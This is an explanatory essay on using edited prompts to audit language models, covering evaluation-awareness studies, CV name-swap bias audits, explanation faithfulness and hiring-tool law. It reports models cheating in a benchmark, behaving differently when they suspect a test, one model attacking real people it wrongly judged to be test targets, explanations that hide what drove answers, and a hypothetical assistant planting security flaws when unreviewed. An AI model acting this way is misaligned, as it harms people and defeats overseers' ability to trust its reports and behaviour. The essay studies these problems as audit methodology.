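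The second probe's apparent success has a simpler explanation than the one in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which describes the probe as recovering a genuine signal of the context. All the prompts labelled as real use started as users' questions from one collection, and none of the tests did, so a probe that detected what those users tend to ask about would get the same scores. An opening line from a dialogue also gives a reader little reason to suspect a test, so it is unclear what a score of 100% on such lines could mean. Devbunova acknowledges that the dialogue lines only approximate an informal test. Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from two sets of safety tests as real use. If the second probe had learned to detect tests in general, it should have caught at least some of them.

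Whether to hold the format fixed is also debatable. Most people who saw a user's question rewritten with four lettered answers would reasonably think it came from a test. The same dispute arose over names that suggest a social class. Researchers should count the format as part of the evidence if they want to know whether a model suspects a test, but hold it fixed if they want to know whether the model can recognise a test without such an obvious clue.

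Asking several questions makes a measure less dependent on a single wording. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses up to 20 questions about each transcript and reports the share of answers that indicate a test. Seventeen of them mention evaluation directly, which could lead a model to look for keywords. The other three are indirect, and one asks whether the conversation feels spontaneous, with an informal tone. This question avoids the word "evaluation" but asks about style, and a measure of test awareness needs to be separated from style.

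### Does suspecting a test change what a model does?

Current models very often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of the runs in one test before its release. Runs without the thought are therefore hard to find, and a comparison of runs with and without it would have little overlap. But considering whether a situation is a test is different from concluding that it is one. To know whether the model can tell tests from real work, one would also need the figure for real work. If that were 96% too, the presence of the thought wouldn't help distinguish the two.

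*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a much lower figure for the same model from Anthropic's own report. In a behavioural audit, 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for test awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 or more means that a judge found signs inside the model that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. This is a stricter criterion than considering whether the situation is a test, so the two figures don't conflict. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. Finding out would require running the same scenario with and without the cues.

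What a model writes about being tested can also be wrong. In July 2026 an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the security test it was taking. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. An analyst could therefore be wrong to treat the written suspicion as the cause of the attack.

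The simplest cue to vary is an explicit statement that the model is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a scenario with an obvious opportunity to cheat and added one line at the top: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% and 53%. Because the line changed Fable 5.1's rate so little, it is less likely that Fable 5.2's rate fell just because a sentence was added. But the line also states that the benchmark measures behaviour, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to that hint rather than to being told it was in a test. The result comes from one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative.

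In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI studied how models acting as agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it correctly what the test was about changed the rate substantially, and telling it incorrectly changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction. "This is a test" and "this is a test of whether you respect warnings" are therefore different edits. Making a scenario more realistic may change both whether the model suspects a test and what it thinks the test is about, so the two effects could be confused.

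Hsu and Arnesen also compared tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well only when they suspect a test would be expected to do better. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. This comparison involved no edit, and the test tasks could differ from the real ones in other ways, such as difficulty, so the experiment with stated purposes is better evidence that a misunderstood purpose can lower a model's score.

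OpenAI has also tried starting from real texts, which avoids having to make an invented scenario look real. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes replaying real conversations, with identifying details removed, using an unreleased model. At least until the new model takes over, the conversations have the length, detail and stakes of ordinary use. This is a sensible way to predict how a model will behave with similar users, but it can't show how much a suspicion of being tested contributes to that behaviour, because it doesn't vary the test cues while keeping everything else the same.

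## How can an audit use edits that are not clean?

An edit doesn't have to be clean to be useful in an audit, as long as the auditor measures how much its off-target changes could matter. Suppose a company uses a language model to score CVs from 0 to 10, and an auditor wants to know whether it gives lower scores to applicants whose names suggest that they are Black. The auditor plans to change the names, knowing that a name also signals class. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

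1. State which effect the audit should measure. If class assumptions count as a consequence of perceived race, they belong in the total effect. If not, the auditor has to separate them from it.
2. Before editing, list what may change along with the name and what must stay the same. It is too easy to decide afterwards that an unplanned change was harmless.
3. Make several versions of each edit, because any one name has associations of its own.
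4. Add placebo edits, which rewrite the text but leave the target concept as it was. They show how much the score moves anyway.
5. Measure the off-target changes, for instance by asking people what class each name suggests.
6. Report how large a hidden difference would have to be to overturn the result.

### Deciding what may change

The list of permitted changes has to be specific. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a program that swaps gendered words, and the words "black" and "white", in models' answers. It leaves quotations and phrases such as "Black Friday" and "white wine" unchanged, and running it twice restores the original text. But it doesn't change names or indirect cues, and it does change words about other people. On a CV, it could change a referee from "Ms" to "Mr" along with the applicant.

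When every available edit has a drawback, an audit can compare edits with different drawbacks. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how models rank the urgency of emergency patients, changes the patient's gender but keeps the name in one test, so a 59-year-old woman called Keisha becomes a man called Keisha. This keeps the name's other associations fixed, but the model might react to the unusual combination. Another test also changes the name, using names associated with the same race. If both tests show a similar effect, neither the unusual combination nor the new name is likely to be the whole explanation.

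The wording around the edit can also affect the result. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured how far apart models' internal representations of two demographic groups were. In one model, the separation for gender fell from 8.3 to 2.8 when natural paraphrases replaced sentences built from a template. The groups were still easy to tell apart, so the template had exaggerated the difference but not created it. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) also swaps the order of the answer options, because it can affect models' answers.

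### How much does a harmless edit change?

The simplest control is to run the same text twice. *EQUITRIAGE* did this with 500 patient descriptions to see how often a model's answer changed anyway. It also used a stricter control, replacing a name with another of the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah".

Yang and colleagues show why an audit should compare an edit's effect with that of a paraphrase, and not only with the variation between repeated runs of the same text. They repeated a published experiment in which two Llama models decided, for example, whether a patient could manage at home or needed to see a doctor. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the patient's language more hesitant or more colourful. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the output more than repeated runs did. In 12 of those 14, it didn't change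 the output significantly more than a paraphrase did. Across all their measures, edits had a larger effect than paraphrasing in only 5 of 120 tests, all of which involved colourful language and the smaller model.

A placebo edit should be about as large as the real one. The smaller model changed its answer about managing at home in 6% of cases when paraphrases changed 5% of the text, and in 14% when they changed 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore matched each paraphrase to the size of the real edit. They also tried a simpler placebo, an added sentence saying that a family member had come to the appointment. Compared with that sentence, hesitant and colourful language seemed to have much clearer effects, probably in large part because those edits changed more of the text.

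Paraphrases can also make the comparison too strict. Yang and colleagues point out that a paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, so the real edit needs a larger effect to stand out. In one set of 70 scenarios about decisions such as loans, describing a person as Black shifted one model by up to one unit of log-odds, enough to move a 50% chance of a favourable decision to 73%. None of the demographic edits differed significantly from paraphrases, but 70 scenarios may be too few to detect a real difference.

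Counting changed answers can also hide a consistent bias. In the task that predicts occupations from biographies, swapping the gender changed one model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a biography to female consistently moved the model away from "professor" and towards "nurse", by about half a unit of log-odds. The model was usually so confident that this shift rarely changed its answer. An auditor should therefore report the size and direction of the average change as well as the number of changed answers.

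*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), another bias audit, used one placebo word, "standing". Inserting "Black" raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.102 across five models. Inserting "White" in the same position raised it by 0.025, and inserting "standing" lowered it by 0.008. Adding a word is therefore unlikely to explain the result for "Black" by itself. But we can't tell from one placebo word how much the effects of harmless words vary, so a few more would have made the comparison stronger.

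When a language model writes the edits, double rewriting serves a similar purpose to a placebo.

### Reading the CV scores

Suppose the auditor starts with white names that suggest a middle-class background, replaces them, and gets these made-up results:

| The new name suggests | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| The same race and class | 0.00 |
| The same race and a lower class | −0.20 |
| A Black applicant of a lower class | −0.30 |

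The placebo swap, in the first row, changed the score by at most 0.05 in either direction for every pair of names. The last swap reduced the score by 0.30 points, but a lower class alone reduced it by 0.20. If the effects add, race accounts for a reduction of 0.10 beyond class. An auditor who had made only the last swap might have reported the full 0.30 as the effect of race.

That remainder is uncertain because it depends on a single pair of names. If replacing either lower-class name with an equivalent one can shift the score by 0.05, the remainder could be anywhere between −0.20 and 0.00. Averaging over 16 names of each kind would reduce the typical error to a quarter of its size, if the names' individual effects on the score are independent.

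The phrase "if the effects add" also matters. Let R be 1 for a Black name and C be 1 for a name that suggests a lower class, with both 0 for the original names. The change in the score is then

change = aR + bC + dRC

where d is an interaction, an extra effect that occurs only when a name is both Black and lower-class. The results give b = −0.20 and a + b + d = −0.30, so a + d = −0.10. They don't give a and d separately. For that, the auditor needs Black names that suggest a middle-class background, and the reading depends on how they change the score:

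| Change for Black middle-class names | Effect of race among middle-class names | Effect of race among lower-class names |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

The effects of race and class add only in the first row. In the second, the model marks down Black names only if they also suggest a lower class. In the third, if both classes are equally common, the average effect of race is −0.20, twice what the auditor would have reported. Unfortunately, Black names that suggest a middle-class background are the ones readers most often fail to recognise as Black.

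The two groups of lower-class names may still not suggest the same class. Suppose people rate the class suggested by the original white names at 70 out of 100, the lower-class white names at 50 and the lower-class Black names at 47. The 20-point drop between the two sets of white names lowers the outcome by 0.20, or 0.01 per point. At that rate, the 3-point mismatch could explain 0.03 of the remaining 0.10 drop, leaving −0.07 for race. The mismatch could explain the whole 0.10 only if the Black names rated 10 points below the lower-class white ones.

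The auditor should report that 10-point figure so that readers can compare it with the ratings and judge whether a mismatch that large is plausible. The calculation covers only class, and it assumes that every point of perceived class has the same effect and that the model detects class as people do. For traits that nobody rated, the auditor has to argue how large a difference could be, as when setting bounds on bias in statistical adjustment.

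An auditor who wants the total effect of perceived race shouldn't subtract all of the class effect. The total would be between −0.10 and −0.30, depending on how much of the class assumption comes from perceived race.

### Comparing edits with a model's explanations

Auditors can also use imperfect edits to check whether a model's explanations are *faithful*, meaning that they mention what influenced its answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender.

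In a wider test, GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and edited them one at a time. Each tested model answered every version 50 times, which showed how much each edit changed the distribution of its answers. These effects were then compared with how often the model's explanations implied that the concept had mattered. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two matched perfectly. On 30 questions about social stereotypes, the correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. These are older models, and with so few questions the uncertainty is large. For GPT-4o on the stereotype questions, the plausible range was 0.24 to 0.86.

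Matton and colleagues checked 100 of the edits by hand and found errors in 6% of those on stereotypes and 10% of the medical ones. In one question, a Black man fidgets with his pockets while a white woman asks about prices. The edit should have swapped only their races, but it swapped their genders too. In another, the edit should have removed a patient's gender but left "he" and "his" in place.

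Even so, the largest effects are probably real. Edits to incidental details, such as the time or place of a scene, barely changed the answers, so they work as an informal placebo. In one example, GPT-4o was asked which of two volunteers at a bake sale was incompetent, a rich man or a low-income man. Removing or swapping the information about wealth had an average effect of 0.64 on its answers, compared with 0.03 for changing the activity the men had signed up for. GPT-4o never implied in its explanations that wealth had mattered. Many of the medical effects were below 0.10, and a proper placebo would be more important for effects that small.

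The wealth example also shows why an audit may need more than one kind of edit. The models almost always answered that they couldn't tell who was incompetent, and the GPT models gave ambiguity as the reason. When the edit removed the wealth information, they often chose the man who had asked for help. Mentioning wealth had apparently made them more cautious. Swapping "rich" and "low-income" couldn't reveal this, because both versions still mention wealth.

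### What does an unchanged score mean?

If changing the names doesn't change the CV scores, the model may be ignoring race, but there are several other explanations.

Two effects may cancel. The model could take off 0.10 because an applicant seems Black and add 0.10 because the applicant seems less privileged, or it could take off 0.10 for engineering jobs and add 0.10 for nursing jobs. Separate results for each job would reveal the second pattern, and so would comparing the size of the changes, regardless of direction, with the size of the placebo changes. The first pattern is harder to find because the two effects cancel within each CV, so the audit would need names that separate race from class.

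The cue may also be too weak. If the model recognises only 60% of the names as Black and ignores the others, an effect of −0.10 shrinks to −0.06, barely more than a placebo swap can produce. A *positive control*, an edit that should have a large effect, helps detect this. Yang and colleagues asked their models "Is this patient male?" before and after swapping the gender, and the answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one. This shows that the models could detect the cue, but doesn't prove that they did so when answering the other questions. For a *negative control*, an edit that should have no effect, they made the patient one year older. The answers to the same question changed no more often than after a paraphrase.

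The model may also respond to other cues to the same concept that an edit leaves in place. One of Matton and colleagues' medical questions asks how to treat a young woman who has collapsed and is "noted to be anorexic". Removing her eating disorder from the text had little effect on any model's answers. But the text still said that she denied being underweight and refused meals, so the models could infer the disorder. A model that reads a CV without a name may likewise infer race from a degree at a historically Black university. Matton and colleagues expect these remaining cues to matter less when an edit replaces a value instead of removing it, because the model can use the new value. On a CV, however, a new name may conflict with the unchanged university. Changing each cue separately and then all of them together would show whether one makes up for another.

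Finally, the effect may also be present in the placebo. *CleanScore* (2026) studies a different kind of audit, which checks whether a model has seen a test's questions in training. A common method compares the model's scores on the original questions and on paraphrases. *CleanScore* found that having seen the original questions also affected performance on wording the model had never seen. Subtracting one score from the other removes whatever effect the two versions share, so the comparison can miss it.

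The auditor should therefore report a null result as a bound on the size of the effect. The CV audit could support the claim that the average effect was between −0.05 and 0.05 with these names and this prompt, but not the claim that race has no effect on the model's output.

### When the feature is dangerous

In an audit for unfairness, false alarms and missed effects are both harmful. A false alarm can lead a company to abandon a tool that was fairer than its recruiters, and a missed effect leaves applicants exposed to discrimination. If the feature is dangerous, missing it is usually much worse than a false alarm. For example, an auditor might test whether a coding assistant inserts security flaws when a prompt suggests that nobody will review its work. A false alarm leads to more testing, but a missed effect could put the flaws into real software. If missing the effect is 100 times as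 bad as investigating needlessly, it is worth investigating once the chance of a real effect exceeds about 1%.

The errors that matter most are therefore those that hide an effect, such as weak cues, effects that cancel out, and a placebo that contains the same trigger. Strict statistical thresholds can also hide an effect. Yang and colleagues required a p-value below about 0.004 in their medical tests because they ran many tests at once. This sensibly guards against false accusations, but an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour should follow up much weaker evidence.

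Averages are less informative here because a rare failure may be enough to cause harm. If 300 edited prompts produce no security flaws, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. That rate would produce 10,000 flaws in a million similar tasks. The auditor should therefore examine the worst cases and search for cues that trigger failures.

The edited prompts especially need to resemble real work. If both versions look like a test, the assistant may behave well in both, and the line about code review will seem to have no effect. A false alarm can still do harm if it leads developers to the wrong cause. They might train the assistant to ignore that line when it was responding to the format of the prompt, and then wrongly believe they had fixed the problem.

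### Does the law require single-concept edits?

Neither New York City's law on hiring tools nor the European Union's AI Act requires them.

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated tool for employment decisions unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains what the audit must calculate. For each category of race, ethnicity and sex, the auditor calculates the *selection rate*, which is the share of people the tool selects, and divides it by the highest rate of any category to get the *impact ratio*. If a tool selects 40% of white applicants, the highest rate of any group, and 30% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75.

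This is a raw comparison of unedited groups, so it includes the effects of education, experience and any other differences between the applicants. A model that ignores names could therefore have an impact ratio of 0.75. A model that takes off 0.10 points for Black names could have a ratio of 1 if the Black applicants in that group had stronger CVs. The city's audit can detect a disparity that comes from education, which a name swap would miss, but it can't show that the model treats CVs that differ only in the name alike.

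The AI Act is less specific about the method. The amended text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, covers high-risk systems, including tools that screen job applications. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The article doesn't specify whether to compare groups, edit texts or use another method.

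These obligations don't apply to hiring tools and similar high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026. Most of the technical standards meant to spell out the requirements were still unfinished, so a later standard could recommend a particular test.

A July 2026 change to EU law could nevertheless encourage providers to use edited texts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a, which lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. One condition is that other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", can't do the job effectively. CVs with invented names are arguably synthetic data, so a provider may have to consider them before collecting applicants' real ethnicity. These CVs could be enough to test whether a model responds to names,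 but they can't show how often it rejects real applicants from each group.
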